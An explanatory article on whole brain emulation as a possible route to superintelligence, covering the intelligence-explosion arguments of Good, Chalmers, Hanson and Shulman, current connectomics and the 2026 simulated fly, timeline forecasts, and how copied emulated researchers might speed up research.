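# Whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence and self-improving AI

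## Emulated minds, self-improving AI and the idea of two transitions

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Writers shorten the name to "emulation" or "em", and some older texts call it an "upload". Nobody has made one. Since the 1990s, a small group of writers has asked what would happen if somebody did, and several have broadly agreed that emulated researchers, working in many copies and at high speed, would soon produce machine minds far more capable than their own.

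The first transition is the arrival of emulations. The second ends the period that emulations dominate, and most of these writers take it to be the arrival of superintelligent AI.

### Copying a mind without a theory of minds

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three steps for making an emulation: scanning, translation and simulation. A laboratory would scan a brain finely enough to see its connections, software would translate the images into a model, and a large computer would run the model. The scan would supply what is specific to the person, above all the wiring. Neuroscientists would have to work out the functional model separately. It consists of the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with use.

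This procedure does not require a theory of intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how it works. Hanson thought that, in the same way, if the model of each small unit of a brain is good enough, the assembled whole should respond to inputs as the original brain did, even if no one understands the brain's larger organisation. He expected good enough unit models to exist because physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he granted that the models might be hard to find.

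AI built from scratch is machine intelligence that people design or train without copying a brain, such as today's language models. Hanson likened building it to writing the software anew, and his scenario supposes that this is one of the hardest design tasks anyone has faced. If so, computers with the raw power of a brain could exist well before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent, and copying a brain would produce intelligent machines first.

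Brain-inspired AI lies between the two. Its designers borrow principles from the brain, such as learning from reward, without copying a particular person or most of the biology. Bostrom, who calls it "neuromorphic AI", compared the approaches in The Conversation in 2014. He wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He also thought emulation research would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person. This is a reason to doubt that emulations would ever exist without competition from brain-inspired AI.

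A language model can already imitate a particular person, so "emulation" needs a stricter definition. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for a model that reaches the same outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their counterexample is a language model that reproduces a person's style and opinions after being trained on their diary. The diary holds far less information than the person's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

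Emulating a brain still requires a great deal of knowledge about its parts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, divides the functional model by timescale. The biophysics of how a neuron responds over milliseconds is well established. How its connections strengthen, weaken or disappear over hours and weeks depends on molecular machinery that nobody can yet model with confidence, and the memo treats this as the critical uncertainty. A model that includes only the millisecond responses is called a frozen emulation, which can react but cannot learn or form memories. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes one that Eon Systems showed in March 2026. This model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons walks and grooms in a simulated body but forms no memories.

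An emulated physicist who could not form lasting memories would be a poor researcher, since she would lose track of any problem that took longer than a few minutes. For emulations to matter in the way the argument supposes, they must also reproduce the slower changes by which a brain learns. Whether such emulations would be conscious is a separate dispute that does not affect the argument about transitions.

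### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a similar machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". A system of this kind is now called self-improving AI, meaning AI whose work makes it, or its successors, better at improving AI. Good also held that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both. Emulation seems to avoid that requirement, at least up to human level.

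David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into stages. He uses AI for machine intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for anything beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he pictures as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The move from AI+ to AI++ rests on his proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is the most promising target for opponents. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, each generation would be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. An explosion requires gains to stay large enough for long enough, and Good's reasoning alone does not show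 that they will.

Another argument is based on speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a very short version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them, and that the researchers are programs. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends. The feedback is harder to dismiss, since researchers who run on computers, as emulations would, benefit from improving those computers.

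A single emulation of an ordinary person would count as AI in Chalmers's scheme, but not as greater-than-human intelligence. He distinguishes methods that can easily be extended to produce greater intelligence from methods that cannot. Programmers can usually improve a program or a system's learning algorithm. Making an already faithful emulation more faithful, however, would not make it more intelligent, because a perfect copy of a physicist is only as clever as the physicist. Chalmers also does not count speed as intelligence. At a thousand times human speed, the copy would do nearly three years of thinking in a day but would be no cleverer. This classification is debatable, since ten thousand such copies might outperform any existing institute even if none of them were cleverer than a human.

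Still, the distinction explains why the argument needs a second transition after emulations arrive. Chalmers suggests that fast or numerous emulations might create AI+ themselves, that people might modify emulations to make them more intelligent, or that designers might learn how cognition works from brain simulations.

### How one transition would lead to the other

The full argument took about twenty years to develop. In 1994, Hanson described a world in which emulations come before human-level AI, with cheap copying, a population explosion and falling wages. Yudkowsky contributed the accelerating loop in 1996 and later debated Hanson. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson summarises Yudkowsky's position as the belief that someone will soon design an artificial mind that can grow quickly from stupid to brilliant. In 2010, Chalmers restated informal claims about a "singularity" as premises that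 one can accept or deny. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examined what an organisation could do if it had the power to save, test and delete copies. Anna Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in a talk after 2008, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She argued that a world with emulations is "not a stable state", because emulated researchers would design AI faster than biological ones. Bostrom's 2014 book compared the safety of emulation with that of other routes to superintelligence.

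Put together, their contributions give a chain:

1. Someone emulates a human brain well enough for the emulation to learn and work.
2. Its owners, or the emulation itself, make many copies and run them faster than a biological brain.
3. The copies do research, including research on computing, neuroscience and AI.
4. With the results they improve their own minds, or they design better minds from scratch.
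5. Superintelligence, or some other change as large, ends the period that emulations dominate.

A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of an emulated expert is ready at once, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories can make hardware and someone can pay for it. Hanson pointed out that this does not require many volunteers. If a single able contract lawyer is willing to keep making copies as long as each can earn enough to cover its costs, her copies could become a large share of all contract lawyers. He also listed mathematics among the trades open to an early emulation with only crude eyes and fingers, which suggests that some kinds of research would be among the first jobs emulations take over.

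How sudden the change would be depends on which requirement is met last. If neuroscience comes last, there will already be enough computing power to run many copies of a new kind of mind as soon as it arrives. This existing computing power is called a hardware overhang. Salamon describes how digital minds could then multiply rapidly to billions of copies. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be few and slow, and the later steps will start gradually.

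She argues that emulations would lead to better minds if human researchers can design AI from scratch, because emulated researchers can do it faster. This is in tension with Hanson's starting point. He expects emulations to come first because designing intelligence is extremely hard, but the harder it is, the longer emulated researchers will need too. Running a thousand times faster would reduce a century of work to five weeks only if thinking time were the only constraint.

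Emulations might instead improve themselves. Salamon likens the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can change one part without disturbing others. Shulman proposes getting around this through trial and error. Experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of schooling, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might make it more productive.

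The sequence can also stop before superintelligence. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. Prevention might be easier in a world with emulations than it is now. Shulman imagines police forces of identical copies with trusted loyalties, each replaced after a short period by a fresh copy from the same saved state so that its values have no time to drift. Such a force could watch laboratories in extraordinary detail. But rapid competition would make prevention harder. In Hanson's models, which Shulman cites, an emulation economy doubles perhaps every few weeks, so anyone who paused for caution would quickly fall behind. A different technology, such as nanotechnology, might also end the emulation period before AI did.

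### The argument now that AI is ahead

Events have not followed the order Hanson imagined. As of December 2026, AI built from scratch is far ahead of emulation, and AI systems do a growing share of AI research. No human emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Costandi (2026) points out in *Afterlife* that even preserving a brain with its microscopic structure intact poses major technological challenges.

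Leading AI researchers have not put much faith in the emulation route. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence. But the success of AI built from scratch was not obvious in advance either. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

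The argument is still worth studying because it is an early worked-out case of copyable researchers speeding up research. Any software can be copied and run on faster hardware, and Salamon lists both among the reasons why AI built from scratch could bring rapid change. With emulations, the worker's abilities are already known, so one can ask what a million copies of a competent human scientist, running at ten times normal speed, would add without first having to guess how clever the machine is. Part of the answer applies to the AI systems that do research today, although their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

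It also bears on what might happen if governments halted AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is sceptical of nearly every proposed use for emulations, and finds the strongest case for investing in them under a global moratorium, which could give the slower technology time to arrive. It roughly estimates a 1 per cent chance of a world that both coordinates on a moratorium and has a use for emulations. The chain would matter to anyone drafting the moratorium's terms, because if Salamon is right about emulated researchers, a ban that stopped existing AI projects but left emulations free to work on AI would postpone superintelligence without preventing it.

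## What a first human emulation would take and when it might arrive

The first step is a working emulation of one human brain. To make it, a laboratory would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin slices and image the slices finely enough to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice. The laboratory would then have to identify the molecules at the synapses, fit a functional model to the data, and run the model on a computer. Researchers have done a simplified version of this procedure for the fruit fly. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

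### Imaging a whole brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits for each synapse, enough to record which neurons it connects, its location, its type and its strength. This comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2 petabytes, which would fit on about a hundred large hard disks. The scan images that contain this information would take up about 10²¹ bytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), some 500,000 times as much.

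To show individual synapses, a scan needs a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and no method comes close to that throughout a living brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging resolves about 100 micrometres, which is several thousand times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy resolves about one micrometre, but only in the outermost millimetre of tissue. Scanning would therefore destroy the brain, and anyone who wanted to become an emulation would have to die before the scan or during it.

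An electron microscope easily resolves synapses, but only in slices about 30 nanometres thick. The fastest machines record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. According to the memo, 20 machines would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion at present prices.

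Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. A laboratory infuses the brain with a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue to between 16 and 24 times its original size, so that an ordinary light microscope can distinguish details that would otherwise blur together. The most advanced version, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, a rate several times slower than electron microscopy. A faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, already collects voxels 56 times as quickly, but its resolution is too coarse for tracing neurons. If its speed could be combined with LICONN's tissue preparation, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. The memo's figures compare as follows.

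| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | LICONN with faster optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 10 nm or finer | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | The same, if the combination works |
| Microscope-years for a human brain | 190,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 |
| Rough cost today | $100 billion | No estimate | $4 billion |
| Molecular detail | Shapes only, plus one or two tagged proteins per slice | 4 to 6 proteins per pass, up to 20 with repeated staining | The same |

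The $4 billion figure could be wrong by a wide margin, because nobody has built the combination in the last column and the memo's calculations are back-of-the-envelope ones made with help from the AI model Claude. They still suggest that imaging is mainly a problem of industrial scale. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand people to process tissue, a workforce that a single large factory might employ.

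The last row of the table may matter as much as the cost. Receptors, the proteins a neuron uses to detect incoming signals, help determine what a synapse does. Different receptors look alike under an electron microscope, but a laboratory can tell them apart in expanded tissue by marking them with fluorescent antibodies. Nobody knows how many kinds of molecule a functional model requires. If a team scanned a human brain and then discovered that it had left out an important one, it could not repeat the scan, because the first scan would have destroyed the brain. The memo concludes that any sensible team would first take at least one mouse through the entire procedure.

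### Tracing the wiring

Software does most of the tracing, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two separate ones. People then have to find and correct the errors. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of about 16,000 cells had been finished. At that speed, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

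In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the physician Max Schons, who led the project behind that 2025 report, describes two ways of reducing this labour. Google Research has trained a program, PATHFINDER, on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It rejects joins that would produce a neuron of implausible shape, and cuts human correction about 80-fold. The nonprofit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each a distinctive combination of proteins, which shows up under the microscope as a colour. Cutting 300 billion hours 80-fold would still leave nearly 4 billion, or about two million working years, so a human map requires almost complete automation. Many experts expect to have it soon. Of the steps in the procedure, tracing most resembles the tasks that AI already does well.

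The cost of mapping a nervous system has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to drop to one cent per neuron to map a human brain for $1 billion.

### Fast responses and learning rules

A laboratory with a complete map would still need the functional model. The easier part of that model is how neurons respond over milliseconds. Neuroscientists have spent decades testing the equations for how signals travel through a neuron, and even simple models can reproduce when a neuron fires. Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model of a whole brain needs. Treating each neuron as a single point may be enough, or the model may have to divide each neuron into compartments, which would take about 100 times as much computation.

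The slower part is the learning rules. Synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily over seconds and more durably over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, new synapses form and old ones disappear. Existing models reproduce the changes that follow standard patterns of laboratory stimulation, but they may fail for the irregular signals of ordinary life. The main difficulty is measurement. Researchers have to destroy tissue to see its synapses in enough detail, so they cannot look at the same synapse again an hour later.

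Errors in the learning rules could have serious effects. According to the memo, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage. Patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue, however, can often still think and speak. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent but altered, like a person after long use of a drug, and might be "effectively drunk or insane".

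The comparison with injury may overstate how much error an emulation could tolerate in neurons' fast responses. An injury removes some neurons and leaves the others working normally, but a mistake in the functional model would affect every neuron of the same type. General anaesthetics change fast signalling throughout the brain and stop thought altogether.

Most demonstrations of brain emulation, and most estimates of what it would require, leave out long-term learning. Such a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not do research. Written notes would not help an emulated researcher much, because she would have to read and understand them again every few minutes, and restarting her from the saved state would only restore her memory as of the day of the scan.

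To work out these rules, researchers would need a very large number of measurements, each recording how a neuron of a given type and state changed after receiving certain signals for a certain time. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them at a chosen moment to read their molecular state. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the memo's optimistic estimate for imaging the brain, and nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. Researchers could also simulate the molecules of a synapse on a computer. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, although better algorithms might lower the cost.

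Later emulations would probably not require this full expense again. People seem to differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes, so a second emulation could reuse much of the work from the first.

### Worm, fish, fly and mouse

This work has progressed further in some animals than in others. The table shows its state in late 2025, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues, with the mouse's neuron count from Schons.

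| Animal | Neurons | Recorded while alive | Mapped | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half, for minutes at a time | About ten complete maps | Zigzag crawling, with 136 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80 per cent of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brains imaged, correction under way | Holding position in moving water; control of eye position |
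| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete maps of a male and a female brain | Feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a million, in the cortex | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | Parts of the cortex |

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously and individually, which is the report's threshold for a "whole brain". Zebrafish recordings come closest, but they track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

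Zanichelli and colleagues regard data, not computing power, as the bottleneck, and the worm is the clearest example. Researchers have had a map of its wiring for forty years. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Yet nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. An emulation also requires data that the map does not include: how strong each connection is and how quickly each neuron recovers after firing.

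The report describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring map would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 15 seconds. They estimated that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

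Critics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation has failed. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second while it crawls, and no current algorithm can track all the shapes its body takes. A larger animal that keeps still may be easier to record. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the field has yet to show, in any animal, that a map and recordings together are enough for emulation.

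Researchers have already run human-scale models without detailed data on the brain's wiring. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The team had no human wiring map, so they extrapolated one from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's brain, which means the model did not reproduce any particular person's connections. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

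Mapping a large brain looks much more feasible than recording its activity. A laboratory can take as long as it likes to image dead tissue, but it must record activity while the animal is alive, either through tissue that scatters light or with electrodes that damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues measure recording capacity as the number of neurons multiplied by the number of samples per second, and find that it has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The best optical recordings now capture about a million neurons 20 times a second. Covering a human brain at the 200 samples a second that Schons assumes would require nearly a million times that capacity. If the trend since 2008 continued, reaching it would take about fifty years, and the report expects physical limits to intervene first.

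Researchers would therefore use small animals to learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply this to a map of a dead human brain, which would avoid the need to record a whole human brain. Nobody has yet shown that a neuron's behaviour can be inferred this way. Collecting more recordings may not be enough, because different models can fit the same passive recording equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues argue for experiments that switch individual neurons on or off and measure what follows.

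### The simulated fly of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a simulated fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a system assembled mainly from models that other researchers had already published. That is a more modest description than the chief executive's announcement, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues; Shiu is also a member of Eon's team and a co-author of the 2025 report. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The body is a physics simulation with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

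The brain model and the simulated body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When a simulated leg touches sugar, the system activates the brain model's taste neurons, and when virtual dust gathers on the antennae, it activates touch neurons. The model computes how this activity spreads. The system then reads a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions to walk, turn, groom or feed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon acknowledges that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that its simulation of vision is "somewhat decorative", and that the effects of hormones are largely missing.

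These admissions mean that the brain model does little. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, explains that a real fly has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn commands into steps. Eon's model contains none of them. The essay argues that replacing the brain model with a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

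Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to walk. The researchers write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm model.

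The experiment shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence of a faithful brain model. Better evidence would come from comparing activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, as Carboncopies, an organisation that advocates emulation, argues. The experiment does not show that Eon's brain model is equally irrelevant. Eon read its commands from neurons that earlier experiments had linked to turning, walking or grooming, and Shiu's model had predicted some of the activity seen in real flies before anyone gave it a body.

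A less publicised result from 2026 may prove more useful. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that Google Research, the Janelia research campus and other partners have published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest complete brain map so far, and people have checked it. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can try to make the legs move through the fly's own wiring instead of borrowed controllers. Brunton and colleagues caution that modellers must first identify thousands of sensory and motor neurons and connect them correctly to the body.

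Work on fish is beginning to address the gaps in recording and learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish, a kind of data that Zanichelli and colleagues found exceptionally rare. A study led by Columbia University used a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain to model how that circuit learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The model covers a single circuit, but it suggests that maps of dead tissue can help reveal learning rules.

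The collaboration behind the fly map took a decade. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

### Forecasts of the first human emulation

The first detailed plan came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described the capabilities the project would need and argued that extending existing technology could provide them.

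Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later turned the plan into a probability distribution for when emulation might arrive. The model repeatedly draws random values for the computing power an emulation would need, the money available, and progress in scanning and neuroscience, and calculates an arrival date from each set. According to the results Hanson quotes in *Computing cost floor soon*, if emulation is possible at all, there is a 10 per cent chance of it before 2040, 25 per cent before 2047, 50 per cent before 2059 and 75 per cent before 2074. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the median as 2064 instead. The working paper is numbered 1.2, so the two figures may come from different versions.

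Hanson's main complaint is that Sandberg's model assumes the cost of computing will soon level off, approaching a floor by about 2040. If computing kept getting cheaper, some of the later dates should come earlier. But the model can't settle how long it would take to work out the learning rules, which now looks like the greatest uncertainty, because nobody in 2014 had a good way to estimate it.

Schons bases his forecast on conversations with more than 50 researchers and trends in cost. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that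 the dates could slip ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could put a human emulation near the end of the century.

He already assumes further savings in his human budget. In the same essay, he calculates that at current prices, even with correction almost fully automated, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. Cost estimates have fallen on that scale before. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in human correction alone. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million. Because cost estimates can fall about a hundredfold in a few years, a date in the 2040s is little more than an educated guess.

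Schons expects the first emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. It would have a human brain's architecture but no individual's memories. The memo also describes his forecast as one of a frozen emulation, though Schons lists changes in wiring among an emulation's requirements. A generic brain that can learn might have to grow up before it could do research. The argument about transitions depends on emulating someone who is already an expert, which would happen later than the date he gives.

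More funding could bring all these dates forward. The memo estimates that spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. According to the memo, funding on AI's scale would make a meaningful difference but is unlikely.

### The delay after human-level AI

These forecasts assume that people do most of the work. If human-level AI arrives first, AI systems could take over the tracing, design the experiments and write the simulations. The memo estimates how long a human emulation would take from that point with superintelligent help. That time depends mostly on steps that greater intelligence cannot speed up much.

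It allows 3 to 12 months for the functional model. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. A team would need at least two batches, one to derive the learning rules and one to check them, and perhaps four if computer simulations could not replace most of the experiments. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing the emulation's behaviour with that of real mice would take another 2 to 4 months, with more scans if something proved to be missing. The human scan would take a further 2 to 4 months. More microscopes would shorten the imaging (a three-month scan would need about four times as many as a one-year scan), but fixing, expanding and staining the tissue would still take several weeks.

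The steps mostly have to be done in order. A mouse emulation can't test anything until there is a functional model to run it, and no careful team would destroy a human brain before a mouse emulation had worked. The shortest estimates for each step add up to seven months, and the longest to twenty. The memo gives roughly six months as the very optimistic case, in which simulations largely work, nothing fails, and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but suggests that more than a year is more realistic.

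Of the steps that set this minimum time, growing neurons is the one AI has the best chance of shortening. If AI systems learned to simulate the molecules of a synapse accurately and efficiently, one batch of real neurons might be enough to confirm the results. Checking the learning rules is harder to speed up. Testing whether an emulated mouse learns as a real one does over three months requires three months of observations of real mice, and earlier experiments may not have recorded the right data. A cautious team might also insist on emulating a monkey before a human.

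Starting work on emulation early would not help much. The memo's guess is that all the field's work before human-level AI would shorten the delay by between half a month and three months, because AI systems would redo most of it better. Those systems could also improve AI during the delay, so unless someone stopped them, they would have been advancing AI for a year or more by the time the first emulated researcher joined them.

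## How much research a population of emulations could do

One emulated physicist adds one physicist to the world's supply, at a very high price. Writers who expect emulations to transform research assume that labs could also copy her, run the copies faster than a biological brain, restart them from the moment when she worked best, and try out thousands of teaching methods on them. The gain depends mainly on how many computer chips each emulation needs and how much of research consists of thinking.

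### Copies, speed, saved states and schooling

An employer that can copy a trained emulation doesn't have to train each worker separately. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, expects this to change how employers train. A company that trains people wants all of them to turn out well, but one that will copy only its best trainee can accept very uneven results because it needs just one outstanding success.

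On the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, Hanson said he expected most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, even if ten billion humans were available to scan. Such a research workforce would be exceptionally able but would contain few distinct minds. Gwern notes in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* (2012) that people are worse at criticising their own results than other people's. Copies of one physicist would start with the same blind spots, so they would be poor referees for each other until their experiences had diverged. Hanson expects successful teams to mix sources of information and styles of thinking.

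Speed helps with problems that copies cannot divide among themselves. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, one person thinking a thousand times faster might finish it a thousand times sooner, but a thousand people working together would not. Hanson expects managers and programmers to be among the fastest emulations, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks by itself. He imagines a very fast emulation spending what it experiences as a lifetime on a single software system. The same approach might suit a difficult scientific theory. But if thinking twice as fast takes twice the hardware, an emulation running a thousand times faster uses as much hardware as a thousand ordinary ones and does the same total amount of thinking. Hanson does not expect speed alone to add much to economic growth.

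An employer could avoid tired workers by running emulations from saved states. People's output varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and identifying the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that moment and delete it when the task was done. For a longer task, a copy would first learn the background. The employer would then save that copy's state and start further copies from it, each doing one piece of the work. This method for longer tasks would not work with a frozen emulation, which cannot learn.

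Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson, who calls such temporary copies "spurs", estimates the saving at a factor of two or three and notes that the employer loses whatever the copy would have learned from the task. Research includes many short tasks, such as checking a proof or finding a bug. But research also depends on what a scientist remembers of her failed attempts, and a deleted copy leaves behind only what it wrote down, so a factor of two or three is probably too high for research as a whole.

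Shulman regards restarts as a one-time gain and expects more from education, where improvements accumulate. Ordinary experiments on teaching are hard to interpret because pupils differ. Copies of one emulation would start out identical, so any difference in their results would come from the teaching or from chance. Some successful methods would suit only that person's quirks, but others would also help unrelated emulations. Shulman doesn't estimate the size of this gain. Improvements to the emulation software could also build on one another.

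### Superorganisms

Both restarts and teaching trials involve deleting enormous numbers of copies, and an emulation who wanted to keep living would try to escape. Shulman concludes that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Copying emulations would push wages down and hardware rents up until an emulation's wage only just covered its rent. A lineage of copies that got even slightly more work out of the same chips could then outbid the others for them, and emulations who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A government could ban deletion, but its economy might then fall behind that of a country that allowed it.

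Shulman thinks an emulation could plausibly accept being deleted and replaced by an earlier copy of itself. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Even people who don't hold that view might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

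A superorganism could also pay for research more easily. If a company spent a fortune developing a better emulation and that emulation then copied itself freely, its wages would fall to the cost of hardware and the company would recover little of its money. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying out of loyalty, even without patents or courts to restrain them.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of these gains cheaply. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost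 little more.

Hanson also thinks it is hard to maintain shared aims without making emulations less capable. Copies that work in different fields adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a group uses only short-lived copies of one central emulation, they may be much worse at each task than a specialist, even if that emulation is the best on average. Evolution and culture have already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility. Hanson expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and thinks they would cooperate somewhat more easily. He sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

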